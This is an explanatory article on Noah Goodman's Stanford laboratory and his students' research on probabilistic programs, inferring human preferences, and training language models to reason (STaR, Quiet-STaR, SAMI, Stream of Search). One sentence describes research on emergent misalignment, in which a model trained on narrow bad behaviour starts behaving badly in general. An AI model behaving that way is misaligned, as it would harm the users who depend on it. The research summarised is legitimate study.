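# Noah Goodman's students and collaborators in AI safety and reasoning research

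## Goodman's laboratory, its people and its way of modelling thought

Noah D. Goodman is an American cognitive scientist and computer scientist who runs the Computation and Cognition Lab at Stanford University. He models thinking with computer programs that make random choices, and he helped design several of the programming languages researchers use to write such models. A number of his former students and co-authors now work on artificial intelligence. Some try to get machines to learn what people want. Others train language models (programs that predict and produce text) to reason, or look for ways to check what those models do.

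Goodman came to the study of the mind from pure mathematics. *Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman* lists a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2003, and two of his early papers concern the topology of three-dimensional spaces. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a postdoctoral researcher in 2005, began a long series of papers with the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum, and moved to Stanford in 2010. He is now a professor of psychology and of computer science, according to Stanford's *Noah Goodman*.

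His own ties to AI safety are mostly recent. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI, has a profile of him on its website. According to that profile, LawZero's *Noah Goodman*, he became a research scientist at Google DeepMind in 2024 and worked on AI safety and post-training, the further training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. SCAI's *Noah Goodman* (2025) lists him as a contributor to the Singapore Conference on AI of April 2025, and he is one of the many co-authors of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety that came out of the meeting. In January 2026 he announced on his X account, noahdgoodman, that he had co-founded a company called humans&, and by then he described Google DeepMind as a former employer. eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses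 on Human Workers* names the other founders as Andi Peng, Georges Harik, Yuchen He and Eric Zelikman, Goodman's former doctoral student.

Apart from a 2016 paper on inferring preferences, Goodman's publication list has no titles about aligning AI systems with human wishes, or overseeing them, until 2024. By then his former student Andreas Stuhlmüller had spent years running Ought, a non-profit that worked on those problems. Some of Goodman's interest in safety may therefore have come from his students.

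### Thought as a program run backwards

Goodman's laboratory would explain how people guess at one another's wishes by writing a probabilistic program. Such a program makes random choices, and a computer can also run it in reverse, from an observed result to its likely causes. In this example, the program simulates a person who has a wish and some beliefs and picks an action that suits them, with some chance of a mistake. Running it in reverse from an observed action gives the person's probable wishes and beliefs. Researchers call this inverse planning.

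In an invented example of the arithmetic, 30 per cent of a café's customers prefer tea and 70 per cent prefer coffee. Nine times in ten, customers order the drink they prefer. One time in ten, they order the other because they are distracted or want a change. If a woman orders tea, how likely is it that she prefers tea?

Run the program for 1,000 customers. Of the 300 who prefer tea, 270 order it. Of the 700 who prefer coffee, 70 order tea anyway. Now throw away every run that did not end in an order for tea. That leaves 340 runs, and in 270 of them the customer prefers tea, so the answer is 270/340, or 79 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same result without the simulation:

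P(wish | action) = P(action | wish) × P(wish) / P(action) = 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

If she comes back and orders tea again, the figures become 243 runs against 7, and the probability rises to 97 per cent.

Throwing away runs is easy to understand but too slow for most real problems, because if an observation turns up once in a million runs, all the others are discarded. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum acknowledge in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* that the simple general procedure for inference in their language is not usually practical. Much of the laboratory's engineering went into faster methods, and Stuhlmüller co-authored much of that work.

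Goodman and four colleagues published the language, Church, in 2008. It is named after the logician Alonzo Church, who invented the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical system for defining and applying functions. Goodman and his colleagues add one operation to that system, a fair coin toss that picks between two sub-computations. A particular run that uses *n* tosses has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the probability of a result is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that end in it. For example, two tosses both come up true in only one run, so the probability of that result is 2⁻², or a quarter.

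Fair coin tosses are enough to simulate a biased coin. To imitate a coin that lands "true" 70 per cent of the time, a program uses fair tosses to generate the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. It compares them one at a time with the binary digits of 0.7 and stops at the first difference, returning "true" if the random number is smaller. The three authors also state, without proof, a more general theorem that the system can express every probability distribution a computer can calculate.

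Among the features of Church that matter a great deal for modelling people is `mem`, which stores a function's random choices so that they stay the same when the function is called again. Goodman and colleagues illustrate it with a function that assigns eye colours at random. Without `mem`, Bob may have blue eyes the first time the function is called and brown eyes the second. The café model also needs `mem`, because otherwise the program would draw a new preference for the woman at each visit, and her second cup of tea would be no evidence about what she wanted when she ordered the first.

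Because Church can express inference in the same language as the models, a program that models one person can include that person's model of how someone else reasons. For example, it can model a customer who decides how to order knowing that the waiter will guess what they want. Stuhlmüller and Goodman published a paper on this kind of nesting in 2014. Church's successor, WebPPL, is based on JavaScript and is used in the second edition of Goodman and Tenenbaum's online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*.

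A program has to be compared with people before it counts as psychology, so the laboratory describes the same cases to participants, asks them how likely each explanation is, and compares their answers with the program's. It has done this for puns, irony, politeness, vague adjectives and the causes of collisions, among other things.

An obvious worry about this procedure is that the modeller chooses the numbers that go in. If participants put the woman's preference for tea at 65 per cent after one cup, rather than 79, the modeller can raise the rate of slips from 10 to about 19 per cent, and the program will produce 65. But with the same setting the program gives 89 per cent after two cups, and participants may well disagree. The test is therefore very weak unless one setting has to fit many cases. In 2013 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader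 version of this complaint, arguing that researchers in the field had been selective about both tasks and models. Goodman and five colleagues published a reply in 2015. The theorem about expressive power doesn't answer the complaint, because a language that can express any computable model rules none out. Any evidence is therefore for particular programs rather than for Church.

### The people

Eight people appear repeatedly below. The table gives their relation to Goodman and their positions in 2026. The starting years for doctoral students come from Goodman's CV. Stanford also hosts a list of the laboratory's members, though it is partly out of date.

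| Person | Relation to Goodman | Dates | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Doctoral student (degree from MIT), then postdoc | Doctorate 2015; joint papers from 2010 | Co-founder and chief executive of Elicit |
| Owain Evans | Co-author only | Joint papers from 2009 and 2016 | Head of Truthful AI, Berkeley |
| Alex Tamkin | Doctoral student, computer science | 2018 to about 2023 | Researcher at Anthropic |
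| Gabriel Poesia | Doctoral student, computer science | From 2019 | Still a student on the laboratory's list |
| Eric Zelikman | Doctoral student, co-advised by Nick Haber | From 2021 | Co-founder and chief executive of humans& |
| Kanishk Gandhi | Doctoral student, computer science | From 2021 | Postdoctoral scholar at Stanford |
| Ben Prystawski | Doctoral student, psychology | From 2021 | Postdoctoral fellow at Princeton |
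| Jan-Philipp Fränken | Postdoc, co-advised by Tobias Gerstenberg | March 2023 to November 2024 | Research scientist at Google DeepMind |

Few of these people had Goodman as their only teacher. Stuhlmüller took his doctorate at MIT, and his Foresight Institute biography, *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, mentions research with both Goodman at Stanford and Tenenbaum at MIT. In *Eric Zelikman*, Zelikman lists Haber and then Goodman as his advisors. He calls himself a former "Ph.D. candidate", and between Stanford and humans& he worked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In *Kanishk Gandhi*, Gandhi lists Goodman, the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh and the psychologist Gerstenberg as his advisors. He has since become a postdoctoral scholar under Michael Bernstein and Diyi Yang, according to Stanford's *Kanishk Gandhi*.

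Fränken already had a psychology doctorate from Edinburgh when he joined Goodman's laboratory, and he spent at most twenty months there. In *Jan-Philipp Fränken*, he describes his work at the laboratory as post-training and evaluations. He has worked on the post-training of Gemini, Google's family of models, since January 2025. Prystawski now works with Tom Griffiths, a psychologist who has written many papers with Goodman.

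Sources conflict on where Tamkin works. The laboratory's list has him as an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, but in *Alex Tamkin* he says he is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, also places him at Anthropic in its profile, *Alex Tamkin*. Tamkin's own account is safer to rely on because the laboratory's list seems out of date; it still has Fränken as a current postdoc.

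Long Ouyang did his doctorate in psychology with Goodman from 2010 to 2015 and later went to OpenAI, where he was first author of the 2022 paper on InstructGPT. InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human ratings to follow instructions. Michael Henry Tessler, who was also Goodman's doctoral student, from 2013 to 2018, studied how people understand generalisations such as "birds fly". He is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and his stated interests include how AI can learn human values from language.

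### What would count as influence

A list like this can't establish that one laboratory in a psychology department started much of today's research on AI reasoning and safety, though perhaps the laboratory did. It helps to separate four kinds of evidence that people tend to confuse.

The weakest evidence of Goodman's influence is that someone left his group and later took a job elsewhere. Ouyang went from Stanford to OpenAI, but that move alone doesn't show whether he brought any of Goodman's ideas with him or whether OpenAI hired a capable researcher who could have trained anywhere.

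A joint paper is somewhat better evidence of influence, since its coauthors must at least have worked on the same problem. But it doesn't show who had the idea, and when a paper has many authors, some may hardly have spoken to each other. The Singapore Consensus, for example, doesn't show that Goodman shaped Bengio's thinking.

The evidence of Goodman's influence is stronger when the later work uses a method from the earlier work, such as the same way of setting up a problem or the same technique for training a model. The match should be specific, since Bayes' rule, for example, is too widely used to suggest his influence. Even a close match could reflect Tenenbaum's influence instead, because Goodman developed much of his approach with Tenenbaum, and some of the people in the table learned from both men or from Tenenbaum's circle at MIT.

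The strongest evidence of influence is an explicit statement by the later author that an idea came from the earlier work. A biography that names a former advisor is not enough, because it shows only that the author had that advisor.

Evans's case shows how little joint authorship proves on its own. Goodman lists two research papers with him. *Help or hinder*, about how people infer that one agent means to help or obstruct another, has six authors, with Tenenbaum last. It comes from a conference in December 2009, though Goodman files it under 2010. The other is the 2016 paper on preferences, with Evans as first author and Stuhlmüller as second. Evans took his doctorate at MIT and later worked at Oxford. The subjects he now puts first in *Owain Evans* include emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in general, and out-of-context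 reasoning, in which a model draws on facts from its training that appear nowhere in the question. Researchers study both by training language models and then testing them, which requires neither a probabilistic program of a mind nor inverse planning. A chart of co-authors would link Goodman and Evans in the same way whether Evans was working on inferred preferences or on misbehaving language models. The two men's interests did meet in the 2016 paper, but the order of the names makes it at least as likely that Evans brought the question and Goodman's group the tools.

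## Inferring and asking what people want

What a person chooses, what they prefer and what they would endorse on reflection can differ. A man might smoke every day but regret each cigarette and wish he could quit. He chooses cigarettes but prefers not to smoke. On reflection, he might stand by that preference, or he might decide that he only absorbed it from a disapproving family and would rather keep smoking. A program that gives people more of whatever they choose will keep offering him cigarettes in either case.

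The economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, from the 1940s, assumes that people choose rationally, so their choices show what they prefer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) drop that assumption in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They give the example of a smoker whose behaviour a program could predict well while getting his values wrong.

### Working back from flawed choices

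Inverse planning needs a model of how people choose. The usual model allows only for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. If a man fails every day to do what he wants, always for the same reason, a researcher using the usual model will conclude that he never wanted to do it. Evans and colleagues therefore include systematic mistakes in the program that simulates the person, then work backward from the person's choices to infer the mistakes and preferences together.

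Their program starts from the premise that people lean towards the option with the higher expected utility, meaning its worth to them averaged over what might happen. The probability of an action *a* in a situation *s* follows what computer scientists call the softmax rule:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α × EU(a))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and α sets how reliable the person is. At α = 0 the choices are random, and as α grows the person picks the best option more often. If two options differ in utility by 1, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at α = 1 and 88 per cent of the time at α = 2. Mistakes that lose more utility are rarer, whereas the customers in the café example made a mistake one time in ten, however much was at stake.

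The next premise is that people discount the future hyperbolically. A reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. If k = 1, a person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow values the $100 at 100 and the $110 at 110/2 = 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, she values the $100 at 100/31, or 3.23, and the $110 at 110/32, or 3.44, so she plans to wait the extra day. Her preference switches nine days before the first payment, when both options are worth 10. On day 30 the values are 100 and 55 again, and she takes the $100. Someone who discounted rewards by a fixed percentage per day would never switch, because a 30-day delay would shrink both values by the same factor.

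People also differ in whether they foresee that their preferences will change. A Naive agent plans as though its later self will weigh things the way it does today, while a Sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly. In the paper's example, Alice, a Naive agent, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth, a Sophisticated agent with similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

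Some invented numbers show why both walks make sense. Suppose a donut gives 10 units of pleasure at once and costs 6 units of regret one step later. The café gives 4 units at once and 8 one step later, so it is better overall, by 12 to 4. The donut shop is three steps from the start. The café is five steps away by the short route and seven by the long one. With k = 1, and leaving out random mistakes, the values are:

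| Option | Value at the start | Value at the donut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1.30 | 7.00 |
| Café by the short route | 1.81 | 3.33 |
| Café by the long route | 1.39 | not available |

Alice sets off for the café because it is worth 1.81 to her and the donut only 1.30. At the door, however, the donut is worth 7.00 and the café 3.33, so she chooses the donut. Beth works out in advance that she would do the same at the door. The short route would therefore lead her to the donut, worth 1.30, so she takes the long one.

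The last premise is that people can be wrong about the world. If a noodle shop along Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing that. To weigh such explanations, the program tests many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, reliability and type of agent. It starts by treating all values within set limits as equally likely, then calculates how probable each combination makes the observed walk. In Alice's case, the results imply that either her choices are very erratic or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the donut shop, but not so much more that she would have walked past the donut shop.

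Three experiments compared these inferences with people's. In the first, 120 participants already had evidence that the walker liked the café, and they rated temptation as the best explanation of both walks. In the second, participants had no such evidence and wrote their own explanations. The program's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the participants', and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both.

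The third experiment tested whether people would infer that someone might prefer the place they visited less often. Fifty participants saw someone go to the donut shop twice and to the vegetarian café once, by Beth's long detour. Of the participants, 54 per cent judged that the walker preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 0.59. A version of the program that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as a random mistake.

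The match between 0.59 and 54 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the first is a degree of confidence and the second is a share of people. The share is also close to an even split, at 27 people out of 50. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, which puts 50 per cent within range, and the standard formula for 50 independent answers gives a margin of about 14. The experiment still shows that many people don't simply count visits, because if they did, nearly everyone would have said donuts.

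### Why behaviour alone is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a person's behaviour alone does not reveal what they want. The paper splits a person into a reward function, which gives the worth of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even an observer who could predict everything the person would ever do could not work out the reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function there is some planner that connects them.

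The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. So a woman who eats a donut may want nothing and act from fixed habit. She may be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does at every moment. Or she may be perfectly perverse and always pick the option she likes least. All three accounts fit her behaviour exactly. Without further assumptions, a machine acting for her could not rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

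Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, fails here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the woman's behaviour, and the three silly ones contain almost nothing else. They conjecture, with supporting arguments, that a sensible explanation also has to describe her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. They have a firmer, related result that reversing the sign of both the rewards and the planner in any sensible explanation produces another that fits the same behaviour and is hardly any longer, but in which she wants the opposite of everything.

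These results do not apply to the 2016 program because it allows only some planners. Its α is never negative, so its simulated people always tend to choose what they value, which rules out the perverse woman. Under the softmax rule, a woman who wanted nothing would wander at random, so a series of purposeful walks is evidence that she wants something. With planners restricted in this way, choices can help to distinguish an impatient café-lover from a donut-lover.

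But Evans and colleagues assumed these limits rather than learning them from observation, and they acknowledge that this kind of learning requires built-in assumptions. They also treat the undiscounted utility as the person's real preference and the pull of the donut as a bias. Someone else could argue that the woman's real preference is the one she has at the donut shop's door, and that her earlier plans were only good intentions. More observations of her walks would not settle that disagreement.

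The human judges are therefore important to the paper, even though there were few of them. People routinely judge one another's wishes and weaknesses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. Fitting a program to human judgements is one way to give it those assumptions, though it also picks up the judges' errors. The 2016 paper lists finding a different standard as a priority.

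### From watching to asking

Asking people what they want often seems easier than inferring it from their behaviour. An answer is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies, and anyone who relies on answers has to assume that people are honest and know what they want. But most of us make that assumption every day, and a listener learns more from "I meant to go to the café but couldn't resist" than from months of watching.

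Requests leave things out, and a model has to handle that before it can ask a useful question. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of this called AmbiBench. The task is to label sentences X or Y. The label for "The duck is in the canyon" might depend on the animal or on the outdoor location, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. AmbiBench has six labeling rules, and each sentence fits two of them.

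Human participants who got a full instruction and two labelled examples made no mistakes on five of the six rules. Two OpenAI models of the time, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Both were large and had learned from human feedback, as in the InstructGPT work that Ouyang led. The other models did badly, including large models without feedback training and smaller models with it.

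The researchers then blanked out the key words of the instruction. People and many of the models fell to about 50 per cent, which is the best anyone can expect when the examples fit both rules. The exception was negation. When the hidden rule was whether the sentence contained a "not", people got every answer right, apparently because they take it for granted that a "not" matters. This is a small, measured example of the kind of shared assumption Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

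In another experiment, people and models saw up to 20 examples, each followed by the right answer, and had to work out the rule. If the two features vary independently, every example after the first has an even chance of revealing the rule, so a perfect reasoner would have only a 1 in 16 chance of still being unsure after five examples. The model text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, but both did much worse than a perfect reasoner would. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the model's performance superhuman, since people may tire or lose concentration over 20 examples.

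Next they took davinci, a large model without the feedback training, and trained it further on just 272 ambiguous examples from four of the rules. On the two rules it had not seen, it caught up with text-davinci-002. Training on unambiguous examples of the same kind gave no improvement, so davinci seems to have lacked practice with unclear requests. Still, choosing between two rules is much easier than interpreting an ordinary request, which could mean many things.

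In AmbiBench the model can't ask which rule the person has in mind. Belinda Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Jacob Andreas removed that restriction in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). They had a language model question people about, for example, which articles they would like to read or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and then predict their decisions in new cases. People's answers were often more informative than instructions they wrote or examples they labelled. Participants also reported that answering took less effort and that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of.

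That last result bears on the difference between preferring something and endorsing it. A question that makes someone think of something new may uncover or create a considered view. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, so a model that picks the questions has some influence over the answers.

Models were often poor at choosing questions. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Chinmaya Andukuri, Fränken, Gerstenberg and Goodman trained one to choose better, using a loop adapted from STaR, Zelikman's method of training a model on its own successful attempts. One model, the Questioner, talked to another, the Roleplayer, which played a person with hidden preferences. A third model was given those preferences and wrote a good answer to the person's request. The researchers kept the questions that made this answer more probable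 for the Questioner, and trained it on them. They used 25,500 combinations of persona and task, with a model playing every persona. After two rounds, the Questioner's final answers were better than the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks.

### Following written principles

Developers can also tell a model what people want by writing down principles, but they usually still need people to compare pairs of responses and label the one that follows the principles better. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024), by Fränken, Zelikman, Gandhi, Goodman and two colleagues, introduced SAMI, a method intended to work without those labels.

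Their idea is that if a model follows its principles, someone who reads its response should be able to guess which principles it had. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a question *x*, a set of principles *c* and a response *y*, SAMI tries to increase

I(Y; C | X) = E[ log ( p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) ) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability that the model gives this response under these principles. The bottom is the response's average probability across all the sets of principles in use, and E is the average over many cases. Suppose two sets are equally common and a response has probability 0.08 under its own set and 0.02 under the other. The average is 0.05, the ratio is 1.6, and the response scores 0.68 bits. If the principles made no difference to the response, it would score zero. In training, the model writes responses under contrasting principles,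 and the method adjusts the model so that each response fits its own principles better than the others.

A high score shows only that the principles change the model's answers. A model that answered in French under one set and in German under the other would get a perfect score without following either. SAMI therefore relies on the model already having some understanding of the principles, which the training then strengthens. This worked in the experiments, where SAMI-trained versions of the small model Mistral 7B beat the original in 66 to 77 per cent of comparisons on dialogue and summarisation. On dialogue, they also beat the version that Mistral's developers had trained to follow instructions, in 55 to 57 per cent of comparisons.

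SAMI takes the principles as given, but people disagree about principles. Goodman co-wrote *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which argues that AI systems should act on the agreements that the people affected would endorse under the right conditions. Because reaching real agreement takes time and resources, the paper proposes that systems approximate it, using quick rules of thumb when those are good enough and more careful reasoning otherwise.

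### Practising on simulated people

humans&, the company that Goodman and Zelikman co-founded, has taken up the idea of training an assistant on simulated people. eWeek reported in January 2026 that it had raised $480 million before it had a public product, and that it wanted a more interactive model than existing chatbots. In October it released Ampersand v0.1, an assistant that it trained in long simulations with a user simulator called Persimmon. The outcomes that humans& reports for Ampersand concern simulated users, so they leave open how much the training helps real ones.

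Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested that step with other models. They trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in which simulator they practised with. The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. The most realistic one was trained on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. Then 283 people talked to the assistants and said which they preferred.

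Training an assistant with the role-playing model raised its scores with that simulator, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51 per cent of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the original 58 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57 per cent of the time. Suh and colleagues attribute the role-playing model's poor results to its being cooperative and predictable, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

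Both assistants did better in automated tests. On WildBench, which uses language models as judges on 1,024 real conversations, the assistant trained with the role-player beat the original 55 per cent of the time, and the one trained with the WildChat simulator did so 68 per cent of the time. Giving the role-player a real user's opening message, or a personality trait such as impatience, improved its assistant on this benchmark, but that assistant still trailed the WildChat one. Using a larger model as the role-player made no clear difference, whereas a larger WildChat simulator raised the win rate to 75 per cent.

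These results are a reason to doubt that STaR-GATE's 72 per cent would hold up with real people, since its Roleplayer was also a role-playing model. They are weaker evidence about Ampersand, because Suh and colleagues did not test it or Persimmon, their assistants were small, and their simulated conversations ran to at most five exchanges. Longer simulations could teach an assistant things that five exchanges can't, but they also give a simulator more time to drift from human behaviour. Realism helped most in open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. One simple check is to test an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained on. Assistants trained with role-players did much worse with the WildChat simulator, while the WildChat-trained assistant did well with role-players.

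## Training language models to reason

STaR-GATE's training loop comes from a method for teaching language models to reason in writing. A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. In 2021 and 2022, several groups reported that large models solve more problems when they write one. The reason isn't obvious, since the model gets no new information between reading the question and answering it.

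### Why writing out steps helps

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that step-by-step reasoning helps language models because of gaps in their training data. Wikipedia's page on a country usually names the capital, and the capital's page describes its climate, but the country's page rarely mentions that climate. If a model is asked about the climate of France's capital, writing "Paris" first lets it combine two facts it has often seen.

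The same thing happens with three yes-or-no variables, where A influences B and B influences C. Suppose a learner sees A together with B, and B together with C, but never A with C. It learns that B is true 90 per cent of the time when A is true, and that C is true 80 per cent of the time when B is true and 20 per cent of the time when B is false. Going by way of B gives:

P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

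A learner that guesses C directly from A has no examples of the two together, so it uses how often C is true in general. If A is true 25 per cent of the time, and B is true 10 per cent of the time when A is false, C is true only 38 per cent of the time overall, which is about half the correct probability of C given A.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that, in a chain like this of any length, an idealised learner estimates one variable from a distant one more accurately by working through the variables in between than by guessing directly. The learner sees only neighbouring variables together, and a penalty in its training moves every estimate part of the way towards even odds. For two variables it never sees together, only the penalty affects the direct guess, so its guess for a yes-or-no variable is exactly 1/2. Its estimate through the variables in between is a blend of the truth and 1/2.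 If the penalty moves each learned probability in the example a tenth of the way to 1/2, this estimate is 0.69.

The researchers built random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, whose true probabilities they could calculate. They sampled states of each network, wrote them out as text such as "X42=1", and trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on that text alone. With local observation, each sample listed one variable and others near it in the network. With global observation, it listed nearly all of them. In both cases, the researchers chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables, never put both members of a pair in the same sample, and then asked the model about those pairs.

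After local training, the model's estimates were much better if it first wrote out other variables leading to the one in question. After global training, writing them out made almost no difference. Irrelevant variables did not help after either kind of training. A model that was trained on everything, including the 25 pairs, and answered directly needed over three times as much training to do as well as the locally trained model that wrote out variables. When the locally trained model answered directly, its guesses defaulted to the base rate, like the 38 per cent above, rather than to 1/2. The theorem doesn't explain this, as the paper acknowledges.

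The set-up resembles the laboratory's earlier work, since the networks are simple probabilistic programs and each chain of thought is one sampled run. But Goodman (2024) concedes in an MIT talk, *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling*, that such chains wander and don't look much like a person's reasoning.

### Learning from successful attempts

Zelikman had already found a way to train a model to write more useful steps. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, start with a collection of questions and answers that contains no reasoning. Each round of the loop goes as follows:

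1. Show the model about ten worked examples, and have it write a chain of thought and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For each failed question, mark the right answer in the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. If it now reaches that answer, keep the new chain but delete the hint, as if the model had needed none.
4. Train the original model on everything kept, and start the next round with the result.

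Without the hints, the model would never learn from a question it couldn't already solve. The loop stops when scores level off.

Reinforcement learning is training in which a program becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and STaR is a rough version of it. Let J be the expected number of right answers. For a question *x* with right answer *y*, where the model writes reasoning *r* and answer *ŷ*, the direction of improvement is

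∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) × ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

The factor 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer makes the model more likely to write the same reasoning again, and a wrong answer has no effect. Researchers call this outcome supervision because the formula scores only the final answer, not the quality of the reasoning.

The main test was CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out. People get 89 per cent right. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a freely available model that was weak even then.

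| Model and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, shown a few examples with reasoning | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, trained on answers alone | 60.0% |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, trained on answers alone | 73.0% |

Reasoning accounts for only part of the jump from 36.6 to 68.8 per cent, because any training on these questions helps. The fairer comparison is with the 60.0 per cent that the same model reached when trained on answers alone. STaR beat that by almost nine points while using only about 70 per cent of the training questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the score from 5.8 to 10.7 per cent, and the hints made little difference.

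A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. For example, one question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded, correctly, "tree". Random guesses pass the filter a fifth of the time with five options and half the time with two. This is why the plain loop later failed on yes-or-no logic problems. Sampling more varied attempts made the problem worse, because more of them reached the right answer through nonsensical reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main baseline, adds that this kind of training often damages calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right.

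STaR also needs a supply of questions with known answers. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, replaced them with ordinary web pages. Their model writes several short thoughts after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the test of a thought is whether it helps to predict the words that really come next:

reward = log p(next words | this thought) − log p(next words, averaged over the thoughts)

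If one thought gives the next words a probability of 0.03 and the average is 0.02, the reward is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The researchers ignored negative rewards, so the model learns only from its better attempts, as in STaR. In one example, from a page about making magnesium nitride, a thought about the reaction helped the model predict that the first step is heating the metal.

Most words can be predicted without reasoning, so the predictions barely improved on average. The gains came on difficult words. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on CommonsenseQA, without training on either test. The method needs a great deal of computing because the model writes many tokens for every one it predicts.

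### Leaving the mistakes in

Psychologists have long studied problem solving by asking people to think aloud. In his talk, Goodman describes recordings his lab was collecting of people playing the game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from a given set of numbers. One player starts on a combination, says "Oops, no", backs up and tries another. Language models at the time rarely backed up like this. Goodman suspected that their training data contained few examples of it, because people who solve a puzzle post the solution and leave out the false starts.

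Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested that idea on Countdown, a version of the game in which the target varies. A clean solution for making 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 has three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. A search record for the same problem lists more than twenty other combinations before 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

The researchers wrote simple search programs, ran them on 500,000 problems, and trained a small model from scratch on the records. Only 57 per cent of the searches succeeded. They trained a second model of the same kind on 500,000 correct solutions that included no searching. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27 per cent and the model trained on solutions solved 25.73 per cent, even though the second model's training data contained far more correct answers.

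The search-trained model was still slightly worse than the programs it had learned from. Three rounds of STaR added about five points, after which the model stopped improving. After this further training, models solved about 36 per cent of a sample of problems that the programs had failed to solve when generating the training data. They also solved about 4 per cent of problems that none of the programs could solve. This is some evidence that the models found new strategies, though only in one game.

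By early 2025, larger models were backtracking without anyone writing search records for them, and researchers wanted to know why some models learned to do this and others didn't. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both models scored similarly low at first, but Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B about 30 per cent.

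The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' output: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. They linked these to Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's account of human problem solving, which drew on think-aloud studies and described problem solving as a search through possible states. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama. This training can only strengthen what a model already does at least sometimes, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

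To test this, they first trained Llama on 1,000 Countdown attempts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. It did equally well when all the attempts ended in wrong answers, though the reinforcement learning that followed still rewarded correct ones. When Llama was trained instead on meaningless filler of the same length, it reached only 30 to 35 per cent, so extra length alone did not explain the improvement.

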